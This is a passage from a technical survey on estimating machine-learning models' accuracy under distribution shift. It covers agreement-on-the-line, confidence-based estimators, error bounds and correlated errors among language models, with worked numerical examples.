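One objection is that a search through so many subsets is bound to find one with a negative correlation. Weak models will get some images right by luck that stronger models get wrong, and a search can collect those images.

The best answer to this is that the negative correlations recurred in the held-out models, which took no part in the search. Lucky guesses by the models in the search should not recur there. Since many of the models had similar designs, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on some families of networks and tested the result on others. The correlations weakened, but the conclusions were the same.

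In one further control, random subsets of the same sizes kept a strong positive correlation, so the reversal does not come from using fewer images. In another, subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so hard images or bad labels alone don't explain the reversal. But neither control used ID accuracy to search for subsets, so they don't answer the objection directly. A stricter comparison would run the same search on held-out ID data. Even there, the search could find a small subset with a negative correlation without any shift, because weaker models get some images right that stronger ones get wrong.

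The variation between datasets also counts against the objection that the search could reverse any correlation. If it could, it should have found a subset larger than 6 percent of PACS. For the same reason, the 55,000 X-rays are much stronger evidence of a spurious correlation than the small subsets, which are weak evidence.

Even so, the X-ray result is easy to overstate. A correlation of −0.60 corresponds to an R² of 0.36, so ID accuracy accounts for only about a third of the variation in accuracy between models on that subset. Correlation also measures how consistently accuracy on the subset falls as ID accuracy rises, not by how much. A search that leaves out the images on which better models improve most can produce a negative correlation even if those models do only slightly worse on the rest.

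It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. The X-ray subset had about the same share of healthy patients as the full set (39 percent against 38), so label shift is not the explanation. The subset differed significantly in patients' sex and race, in some conditions of the lung lining, and in how many images showed support devices such as tubes, but with 55,000 images even small differences are statistically significant. On the photograph datasets, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

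OODSelect is limited as a forecasting tool because its search needs the correct label for every OOD example and returns a list of particular images. Without a rule for identifying similar images among new ones, a developer cannot tell how many will arrive after release. The method also needs many models, at least 610 for Camelyon17 and 1,010 for VLCS by the researchers' criterion. It is probably most useful on labelled data from an earlier deployment, where it can find kinds of input that developers should score separately in the next validation set.

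### When the worst group matters

If the relevant groups are known in advance, a developer can skip the search and calculate worst-group accuracy directly. But a good worst-group score on in-distribution data does not guarantee a good score after a shift.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tested this with text classifiers trained on documents from two sources. In the training data, about 20 percent of documents from one source and 80 percent from the other were positive, meaning they contained what the classifier was looking for. The main OOD test swapped these shares. The overall share of positives and the share of documents from each source stayed at 50 percent, so neither could explain a drop in performance. The researchers call this swap a provenance shift because it changes the link between a document's source and its label.

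| Task | OOD worst-group accuracy, standard training | After balancing the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes | 83% | 87% |
| Predict patients' deaths from clinical notes | 37% | 47% |
| Detect hate speech | 51% | 61% |

The last column shows results for models trained after the researchers discarded documents until every source had the same share of positives. This method matched or beat nearly all of the more elaborate ones in the comparison, even though it used less data. Choosing a better moment to stop training did not solve the problem, because OOD worst-group accuracy never came close to the ID figure at any point in training.

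Across five training runs with different seeds, Tan and colleagues found no strong correlation between worst-group accuracy on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. This doesn't rule one out, because there were only five runs, all of the same method, and they differed little in ID accuracy. However, OOD performance varied considerably between these runs despite their similar validation results.

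The size of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy much better. Tan and colleagues tested each trained model on a series of datasets in which the ratio between the two sources' shares of positives ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. A linear fit of worst-group accuracy to the logarithm of this ratio had an R² of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three tasks.

Arithmetic may explain much of that regularity. Suppose that a model gets 95 percent of documents right when their label is the usual one for their source, and 60 percent when it is not. If 80 percent of documents have the usual label, as in training, its accuracy is 88 percent. If only 20 percent do, its accuracy falls to 67 percent, although it handles each kind of document as well as before. A developer can predict this drop by reweighting labelled validation data, as long as the data contain enough unusual cases to measure the 60 percent accurately.

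The developer also needs to know the share of positives in each source after release. They cannot read this directly from unlabelled documents, so they need either a labelled sample or a good outside estimate. The forecast also fails if the documents themselves change, for example because doctors at one hospital begin to write their notes differently.

### Lines created by failed training runs

A strong rising line can be misleading too. Training sometimes collapses, leaving a model that gives the same answer to every input. Suppose a developer trains ten models on a task with two equally common classes. Five of them collapse and score 50 percent on both ID and OOD data. The other five have an ID accuracy of 95 percent, but their OOD accuracies are 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent.

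A line fitted to all ten models on the probit scale has an R² of 0.84, but this is not good evidence of accuracy-on-the-line because it reflects only the gap between models that work and models that don't. The working models have identical ID accuracies, so the line predicts the same OOD accuracy for each, about 81 percent, and misses the best and worst of them by about 10 points.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against outliers in their own results by also calculating a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. That would not help here, because the rank correlation for the ten models is 0.93, slightly higher than the ordinary correlation of 0.92. A better check is to remove every model that scores at chance and fit the line again. Partly trained models are still useful to widen the range of accuracies, because they have learned something that the shift can affect.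 A collapsed model would score 50 percent after any shift that kept the two classes equally common, so it provides no information about this shift.

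## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line relating ID to OOD accuracy without labelled OOD examples. They measure agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. If two networks give the same label to 820 of 1,000 new photographs, their agreement is 82 percent, and calculating it doesn't require the correct labels.

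### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek and colleagues compared hundreds of independently trained networks on more than 20 shifts. They plotted pairs of networks as points, with the pair's agreement on ID data on one axis and its agreement on OOD data on the other, both on the probit scale. They report three regularities, which together they call agreement-on-the-line:

1. Where OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of ID accuracy (an R² of at least 0.95), OOD agreement is also close to a linear function of ID agreement.
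2. The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. Where the relation between accuracies is weak (an R² of 0.75 or less), the relation between agreements is weak too.

The second regularity makes a forecast possible. It is surprising because two networks could agree on every image and be wrong about all of them. It held for pairs of networks with different designs and for checkpoints from a single training run. It did not hold for older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, whose agreements often followed a different line from their accuracies.

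### From agreements to an accuracy estimate

Baek and colleagues turned these regularities into two procedures, ALine-S (for "simple") and ALine-D. Both need several models, a labelled validation set and unlabelled data from the shifted source. ALine-S has four steps:

1. Measure each model's ID accuracy on the validation set.
2. Measure every pair's agreement on the validation set and on the unlabelled data.
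3. Fit a line to the pairs: Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.
4. Put each model's ID accuracy into the same line, a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b, and convert the result back to a percentage.

ALine-S gives the same forecast to any two models with the same ID accuracy, even if one of them gives very unusual answers on the new data. ALine-D also uses each model's own OOD agreements. Write u₁ and u₂ for the unknown OOD accuracies of two models on the probit scale. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, then

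(u₁ + u₂)/2 = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a × [average Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)].

The term in brackets is the gap between the pair's accuracy and its agreement on familiar data. The formula assumes that the gap on the new data equals this gap multiplied by the slope a. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and ALine-D chooses the values of u that best fit all the equations. A unique answer requires at least three models.

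Suppose models A, B and C have ID accuracies of 90, 92 and 94 percent and agree as follows:

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | Right-hand side of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 77% | 0.883 |
| A and C | 90% | 79% | 0.923 |
| B and C | 92% | 82.5% | 0.999 |

The line through the three pairs has a slope of 0.856 and an intercept of −0.275. Adding the two right-hand sides that involve model A and subtracting the third gives A's value: 0.883 + 0.923 − 0.999 = 0.807, or about 79.0 percent. The estimates for the other two models are 83.1 and 85.1 percent. ALine-S would give 79.4, 82.3 and 85.4 percent, so the ALine-D estimate is higher for B and lower for the other two.

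A developer would want more than three models but may not need hundreds. Baek and colleagues found that sets of fewer than 15 usually gave good estimates when agreement-on-the-line held. A developer can also use saved checkpoints from a single training run instead of separate models. With checkpoints from one run, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 2.19 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

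### How closely the two lines match

CIFAR-10.2, the second remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, is the clearest exception to the second regularity. The agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226, while the accuracy line has a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287. For a model with 90 percent ID accuracy, or 1.282 on the probit scale, the agreement line predicts 80.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 (0.849 on the probit scale), and the accuracy line predicts 75.7 percent (0.697). A developer without labels would therefore expect about 20 errors per 100 images, but the model would make about 24.

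For a model with 99 percent in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line predicts an error rate of 4.2 percent, and the accuracy line predicts 6.7 percent. The gap in percentage points is smaller, but the agreement line now underestimates the error rate by more than a third.

The same calculation for every shift on which Baek and colleagues report two strong lines gives:

| Shifted data | Forecast from the agreement line | Forecast from the accuracy line |
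|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 81.4% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 76.3% | 75.4% |
| FMoW satellite images | 86.5% | 85.5% |

The forecasts are for a hypothetical model with 90 percent ID accuracy. The agreement line overestimates accuracy in every row, usually by one or two points. When Baek and colleagues refitted the lines on 1,000 random sets of ten models, the difference in slope was statistically significant only for CIFAR-10.2. But that test compared slopes one shift at a time, so it would not detect a small bias in the same direction on all six.

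### Comparison with other estimates

The next table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points of accuracy. Thresholded confidence estimates accuracy as how often a model's confidence exceeds a cut-off chosen on validation data, and plain agreement uses two models' OOD agreement as the estimate of their accuracy.

| Shifted data | ALine-D | ALine-S | Thresholded confidence | Plain agreement |
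|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| FMoW satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

Correcting for the ID gap clearly improves the estimates, since both versions of ALine beat plain agreement on nearly every shift. Their advantage over thresholded confidence is small where the linear correlations are strong, and on ImageNet-V2 thresholded confidence is better. Thresholded confidence tends to fail on weak models, while ALine works about as well on them as on good ones. On iWildCam, even a model's average confidence was slightly more accurate than ALine-D, with an error of 4.46 points.

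As with the accuracy line, even an average error of 1.30 points is too large to forecast a failure rate of 1 percent.

### Why disagreement can equal error

Plain agreement has a simpler theory than ALine. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds or data orders. Two networks that are each wrong on 10 percent of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0 percent of inputs, if their mistakes are identical, to 20 percent, if they never fail on the same input. On new data from the same source, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. The error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so disagreement tended to understate error slightly.

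Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two networks agree equals their accuracy, on average, if the networks are calibrated as a group. Suppose 70 percent of training runs label a certain kind of image "cat" and the other 30 percent label it "dog". Two random runs then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. The group is calibrated if 70 percent of these images really show cats and the rest show dogs. A random run is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 58 percent. If only half the images show cats after a shift, accuracy falls to 50 percent but agreement stays at 58 percent.

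Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that forecasting accuracy from disagreement is circular, because a developer needs labels from the new source to check whether the group of models is still calibrated there. They also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. It was worse still on CINIC-10. Even so, the error rate kept rising almost linearly with the disagreement rate, which calibration does not explain.

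Jiang and colleagues made only a limited claim about shifted data. They tested networks on a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Disagreement between pretrained networks roughly matched their error for most combinations of training and test style. It did not when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, or trained on either photographs or sketches and tested on the other.

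ALine requires only a regular relation between the gap separating agreement from accuracy on the old data and the same gap on the new data. The gap doesn't have to be zero, and for most of the CIFAR-10 pairs that Baek and colleagues examined, it wasn't, either before or after the shift. Calibration theory does not establish when the relation will hold.

### A theory with two intercepts

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* derives such a relation for random-feature models, the kind that Tripuraneni and colleagues had used to study accuracy lines. These models predict a number, so the paper defines disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. If the models have more random features than training examples and no penalty on large weights, then

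OOD disagreement = a × ID disagreement + b, and

OOD error = a × ID error + b′.

The slope a is the same in both equations. It depends on the covariance of the inputs and the shape of the network's response, and a developer can estimate it without labels. The intercepts b and b′ can differ. For two models with different random features and the same training examples, b is exactly zero, while b′ depends partly on how noisy the labels are, which a developer cannot determine from unlabelled data.

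The linear relation for disagreement also depends on how the two models differ. It does not hold if they share their random features and differ only in their training examples, or if they have fewer features than training examples. A penalty on large weights makes the relation only approximate.

These results cover covariate shift. A pure concept shift changes the error but not the disagreement. In the paper's experiments on small ImageNet images with artificial fog, and between two Camelyon17 hospitals, random-feature models' disagreement followed a line, but their error showed no clear linear trend. The paper attributes this to concept shift.

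### Lightly fine-tuned models

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks that were trained long enough to become different from one another. Two briefly fine-tuned copies of the same foundation model (a large pretrained model) may share most of their mistakes.

Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways of making the copies differ. They gave each copy's head (the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer) different random starting weights, showed the copies the same training data in different orders, or trained each copy on a different random tenth of the data. The table shows the average relative errors of ALine-D. A forecast of 55 percent when the true accuracy is 50 percent counts as an error of 10 percent.

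| Model and shift | Random heads | Different data order | Different data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, from CIFAR-10 to corrupted images | 14.64% | 37.01% | 35.85% |
| Language models, from questions on Wikipedia to questions on Amazon reviews | 6.34% | 10.30% | 16.21% |
| Language models, from questions on Wikipedia to questions on Reddit posts | 3.48% | 9.59% | 13.94% |
| Language models, from one test of whether a sentence follows from another to a second such test | 11.70% | 15.40% | 15.50% |

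Only random heads reliably brought the agreement line close to the accuracy line. The other two methods also produced strong linear trends, but these were too close to the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement. Copies made with those two methods kept agreeing after the shift while their accuracy fell, so ALine predicted too small a drop in accuracy.

For CLIP, Saxena and colleagues trained only the head, a linear classifier. The good match with random heads shows that agreement-on-the-line also occurs in linear classifiers, although Baek and colleagues had suspected it was limited to full neural networks. Saxena and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why random heads work so much better than the other two sources of variation. All three worked for networks trained from scratch for a long time.

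Language models with different pretraining also gave encouraging results. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested them on four other sources. ALine-D's relative error was 1.6 to 6.3 percent, compared with 4 to 24 percent for thresholded confidence. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters and answered with a span of text from the passage. Saxena and colleagues did not test long written replies, for which a developer would first have to decide when two replies count as the same answer. The method was also unreliable on checkpoints of a language model used without fine-tuning.

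### Whether a poor fit gives warning

Baek and colleagues see a special advantage in ALine because a developer can check whether the agreements lie on a line before trusting the forecast. Their results support this. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the agreements fit a line poorly, with R² values of 0.23 and 0.42, and the forecasts were off by about five points.

Saxena and colleagues found that ALine-D's relative error averaged 14.64 percent over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, and 5.44 percent in a comparison that left out corruptions with an agreement R² of 0.95 or less. On the corruptions they excluded from the CIFAR and ImageNet tests, ALine-D had errors of 35 to 74 percent, and thresholded confidence did better on almost all of them.

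The cut-off for R² has to be strict, though. For ImageNet pictures with artificial glass blur, the agreement R² was 0.87, which many people would call a good fit, yet ALine-D's error was 74 percent. On Camelyon17, R² was 0.59 but the error was 10 percent. A low R² is a reason to distrust the forecast, but it does not indicate how large its error is.

A high R² is much weaker evidence that the forecast is right. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line had an R² of 0.996, but the forecasts still missed by almost four points. Agreement between copies of CLIP that differed only in data order fit a line closely, but the slope was wrong. In the random-feature experiments, disagreement followed a line when error did not. R² measures how closely the models' agreement follows a line, so it can be high even when the models are wrong more often than their agreement suggests, as they were in all of these cases.

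### Shared mistakes among language models

Two models agree when both are right or both give the same wrong answer. The following example shows how shared wrong answers affect ALine. Two models each have 90 percent ID accuracy and agree on 88 percent of the ID questions. After a shift, both have 80 percent accuracy. Each question has one right and three wrong options, and the slope of the agreement line is 0.85.

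| Questions both models get wrong after the shift | Same wrong answer on those questions | OOD agreement | Accuracy estimated with ALine-D's equation | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 33% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 80% |
| 10% | 60% | 76.0% | 78.7% | 80% |
| 16% | 87% | 89.9% | 91.4% | 80% |

In the first row, the models make their mistakes independently. In the second, they share mistakes to the same degree as on the ID data (half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong), and the estimate is nearly right. ALine can therefore correct for shared mistakes that already appear in validation. Its accuracy estimate is too high if the models share more of their mistakes after the shift, as in the third row, and too low if they share fewer.

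Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from different companies can also share mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

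In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 percent. A developer who used the vote in place of labels would mark at least 6 percent of the best model's answers wrong even though they were correct.

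*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also measured what happens when a single strong model's answers replace the labels. The resulting bias has a simple form:

agreement with the judge − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

A weaker model rarely gets a question right when the judge gets it wrong, so the first term is usually larger and the judge overstates the model's accuracy. The judge marks a stronger model wrong on every question that only the stronger model gets right. In the paper's tests, judges inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the scores of stronger ones. A developer who uses an old model to judge its successor could therefore miss an improvement, and one who uses a large model to judge a small one will probably expect too few failures.

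On other tasks, measured correlations between models' errors vary widely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges, with higher correlations among the most accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of that 0.77 may come from events that would have surprised any forecaster. The two averages are not directly comparable, but even the lower one matters, because in up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

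Agreement between models may also be growing for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to rank the sentences of web documents by importance and compared their choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. With sentence position and length controlled for, pairs of models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024. The models' agreement with readers also rose, but only to the level of agreement among readers. Because the task has no correct answers, this is evidence of similar preferences, not of shared errors.

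None of these studies measured whether language models share more mistakes after a shift than before it, so they cannot show how large ALine's bias would be for current chatbots. The closest evidence comes from the lightly fine-tuned copies, for which the accuracy forecasts were too high. Overestimating accuracy before a release is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the developer expects fewer failures than users will encounter.

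Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labelled examples to find shared mistakes, which would also help with ALine. With 200 labelled examples from the new source, the margin of error on an accuracy of 76 percent is about six points. That is small enough to show that a forecast of 90 percent is wrong, but too large to detect the 4.5-point gap on CIFAR-10.2. With 1,000 examples, the margin is under three points, which is small enough to detect that gap too.

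## Other estimates from unlabelled data, and their limits

Estimating accuracy from agreement requires several models. A developer with only one model can instead look at how the inputs have changed or how confident the model is on the new inputs. These methods all use labelled in-distribution (ID) data and unlabelled out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are never enough by themselves to determine OOD accuracy.

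### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Suppose a clinic tests a classifier on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have an infection. The classifier labels everyone with a cough as infected and everyone else as healthy. Of the infected patients, 160 cough, and so do 80 of the 800 healthy ones. The classifier therefore misses 40 infected patients and labels 80 healthy ones as infected. That makes 120 errors, so its accuracy is 88 percent.

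At a second clinic, 45 percent of patients cough instead of 24 percent, and nobody knows yet who is infected. At least two explanations fit:

- **Covariate shift.** More people cough, but a cough means the same as before: two thirds of coughing patients are infected, and so is 1 in 19 of the others. The error rate is 0.45 × 1/3 + 0.55 × 1/19, so accuracy is 82.1 percent.
- **Label shift.** Half of the patients are now infected, but infected and healthy people cough as often as before. The error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, so accuracy is 85 percent.

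The labelled data from the first clinic and the unlabelled data from the second are identical in these two worlds. An estimator that uses only those data must return the same number in both, so it is wrong in at least one. The safest estimate, 83.55 percent, is about 1.5 points off in each. Collecting unlabelled data from more patients would not help, because the share of patients who cough is the same in both worlds. If the relationship between coughs and labels could change in any way, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

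*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined only if the data and the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. If two labelling rules remain possible, a classifier that follows the first is perfectly accurate under that rule and less accurate under the second. Anyone who knew p(y|x) could also build the best possible classifier for the new source, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

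Estimators can still work well in practice, because real shifts are rarely the worst possible. But *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) points out that trusting a method because it worked on earlier shifts means assuming that its unstated conditions will hold on the next one.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It gives each labelled ID example the weight

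w(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x),

and the estimate is the weighted share of correct answers. At the clinic, coughing patients get a weight of 0.45/0.24 = 1.875 and the others get 0.55/0.76 = 0.724. The 80 errors on coughing patients then count as 150 and the other 40 as about 29, which gives 82.1 percent accuracy. A developer who assumed label shift would weight by label instead, with 2.5 for infected patients and 0.625 for healthy ones, and get 85 percent.

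The method also requires every kind of OOD input to occur in the ID data. If the ID data contain only photographs, for example, no weighting can make them represent cartoons. For complex inputs, developers usually can't calculate the two probabilities, so they train a classifier to distinguish ID from OOD inputs and derive the weights from its output.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show what happens when the assumption is wrong. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. They compared importance weighting with a method based on optimal transport, which pairs new records with old ones so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible, then reuses the old labels. This method assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in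 the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database fault set listening to zero for half of them | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Many subscribers with a false zero were still listening and had no particular reason to leave. Importance weighting treated them like people who had stopped listening. When both changes happened together, each method did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

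### Estimates from a model's confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for every class, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The simplest estimate of OOD accuracy is the average confidence on the new inputs. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) reports that this is too optimistic, and proposes the difference of confidences (DoC):

estimated OOD accuracy = ID accuracy − (average ID confidence − average OOD confidence).

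DoC allows for an overconfident model but assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount after the shift.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), the thresholded confidence that Baek and colleagues compared with ALine. It chooses a cut-off so that the share of validation examples below it equals the validation error rate. The estimate is then the share of OOD examples above the cut-off. Here is a made-up set of ten validation examples and ten new ones:

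| Validation confidence | Model's answer | Confidence on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | Right | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | Right | 0.91 |
| 0.92 | Right | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | Right | 0.82 |
| 0.85 | Wrong | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | Right | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | Right | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | Right | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 0.52 |

1. The model gets two of the ten validation examples wrong, so two must fall below the cut-off.
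2. Any cut-off between 0.60 and 0.70 does this. Take 0.65.
3. Six of the new examples are above 0.65, so the estimated accuracy is 60 percent.

ATC assumes only that the share of examples below the cut-off will still match the error rate after the shift. Those examples don't have to be the ones the model got wrong. Here the model got one of them right, and one of its mistakes is above the cut-off, with a confidence of 0.85.

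The average confidence is 82.3 percent on the validation examples and 76.4 percent on the new ones. The average-confidence estimate is therefore 76.4 percent, and the DoC estimate is 80 − (82.3 − 76.4) = 74.1 percent. The three estimates span 16 points, and a developer without labels can't tell which is closest to the true accuracy.

Garg and colleagues found that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets. It is less well suited to very accurate models. If a model is 99 percent accurate on 1,000 validation examples, the cut-off depends on the ten examples it is least confident about, and another random sample could move the cut-off considerably.

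### Optimal transport and the mix of classes

A model can also be confident while giving too many inputs the same label. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) addresses this with confidence optimal transport (COT), which assigns a label to every new input so that each class is as common as in the labelled ID data. Of the assignments that meet this condition, COT picks the one whose labels have the highest average probability under the model. The estimated error rate is one minus that average.

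Suppose half of a model's validation photographs showed cats and half showed dogs. The model labels ten new photographs "cat", each with 90 percent confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 10 percent. COT has to assign five of the photographs to "dog", each of which adds 0.9 to the total error, and five to "cat", each of which adds 0.1, so its estimate is 50 percent. That is correct if five of the photographs show dogs, but 50 points too high if all ten show cats.

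COT's estimate of the error rate is never lower than the estimate from average confidence, because moving an input away from its most probable label can only add to the transport cost. This usually helps, since average confidence tends to underestimate errors. A variant called COTT applies a cut-off to the transport costs, much as ATC does to confidence. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges that the formula rests mostly on heuristics and observation.

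The assumption about class shares does not have to hold exactly. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) made some classes rarer in distorted ImageNet pictures. A version of COT that assumes equally common classes still tracked accuracy when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one, but became less reliable below that ratio.

### A limit on the error instead of an estimate

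Rosenfeld and Garg found that existing estimators usually overestimate accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy is low. They therefore looked for an upper limit on the error. Their method trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the model on ID data and disagree with it as often as possible on OOD data. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ = OOD disagreement − ID disagreement.

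If the critic's answers were the correct labels, Δ would be exactly the rise in the model's error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true labels give a Δ no larger than the critic's. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then follows that

OOD error ≤ ID error + Δ + √((n_ID + 4n_OOD) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_ID n_OOD)),

where n_ID and n_OOD are the numbers of examples and the first two terms come from those samples. Suppose the ID error is 5 percent, and the critic disagrees with the model on 2 percent of ID examples and 17 percent of OOD ones. With 10,000 examples from each source and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points. The limit is 5 + 15 + 3.4 = 23.4 percent, so accuracy should be at least 76.6 percent. Even a model with no ID errors and a Δ of zero would get a limit of 3.4 percent, so the method can't certify a very low failure rate without far more data.

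The bound by Ben-David and colleagues must allow for disagreement between any two models of a given type. Rosenfeld and Garg consider only disagreement with the model in question, which makes their bound much tighter. A flexible enough critic could disagree with the model on every OOD input and make the bound useless, so they use simple critics, namely linear classifiers on the network's internal features or output scores.

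The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to make the model look bad, whereas nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. But Rosenfeld and Garg note that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. A developer therefore can't confirm the assumption without labels.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) gives one reason why the limit is often too cautious. Some OOD inputs look just like ID inputs, so the critic has to both agree and disagree with the model on them. Overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) trains another classifier to tell ID and OOD inputs apart, then gives less weight to disagreement on OOD inputs that resemble ID inputs. This adds the assumption that the model makes no more mistakes on those OOD inputs than on the ID inputs they resemble, which a concept shift could break.

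The table compares the methods on a range of image datasets and one set of online comments. The last column gives the share of predictions that did not overstate accuracy.

| Method | Average error, percentage points | Predictions that did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 16% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
| COT | 7.0 | 25% |
| Disagreement discrepancy | 15.3 | 99% |
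| ODD | 11.9 | 93% |

The last two rows are for critics that use the model's output scores. ATC's estimates are the most accurate on average, but they overstated the model's accuracy in about seven cases out of ten, by 8.2 points on average. ODD overstated it much less often, and by only 2.9 points. Its 7 percent failure rate is well above the 1 percent that δ = 0.01 allows, so its assumptions must sometimes have failed. The table leaves out networks trained to make the two sources look alike internally. On those networks, the share of safe predictions fell to 75 percent for disagreement discrepancy and 73 percent for ODD.

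### Results on natural shifts

Researchers often test these methods on artificially blurred or noisy images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten of them on 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets, most of which contain natural shifts. For each dataset, it calculates the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 when the method puts the models in the right order.

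Averaging the published correlations for five of the methods gives:

| Type of shift | ATC | DoC | Agreement between models | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruptions (4 datasets) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Other shifts (22 datasets) | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Worst group only (3 datasets) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.89 | −0.85 |

Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods passed on distorted CIFAR-10 images, and none did on the iWildCam animal photographs. Of the 25 datasets without artificial corruptions, there were only two on which more than half of the methods passed.

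The type of shift seems to matter more than whether it is natural or artificial. Nine methods also passed on NICO++, a set of images of objects in different surroundings, such as grass and water. Yu and colleagues suggest that this shift changes the inputs much more than the relation between inputs and labels. Only two methods passed on TinyImageNet-C, although its distortions are artificial.

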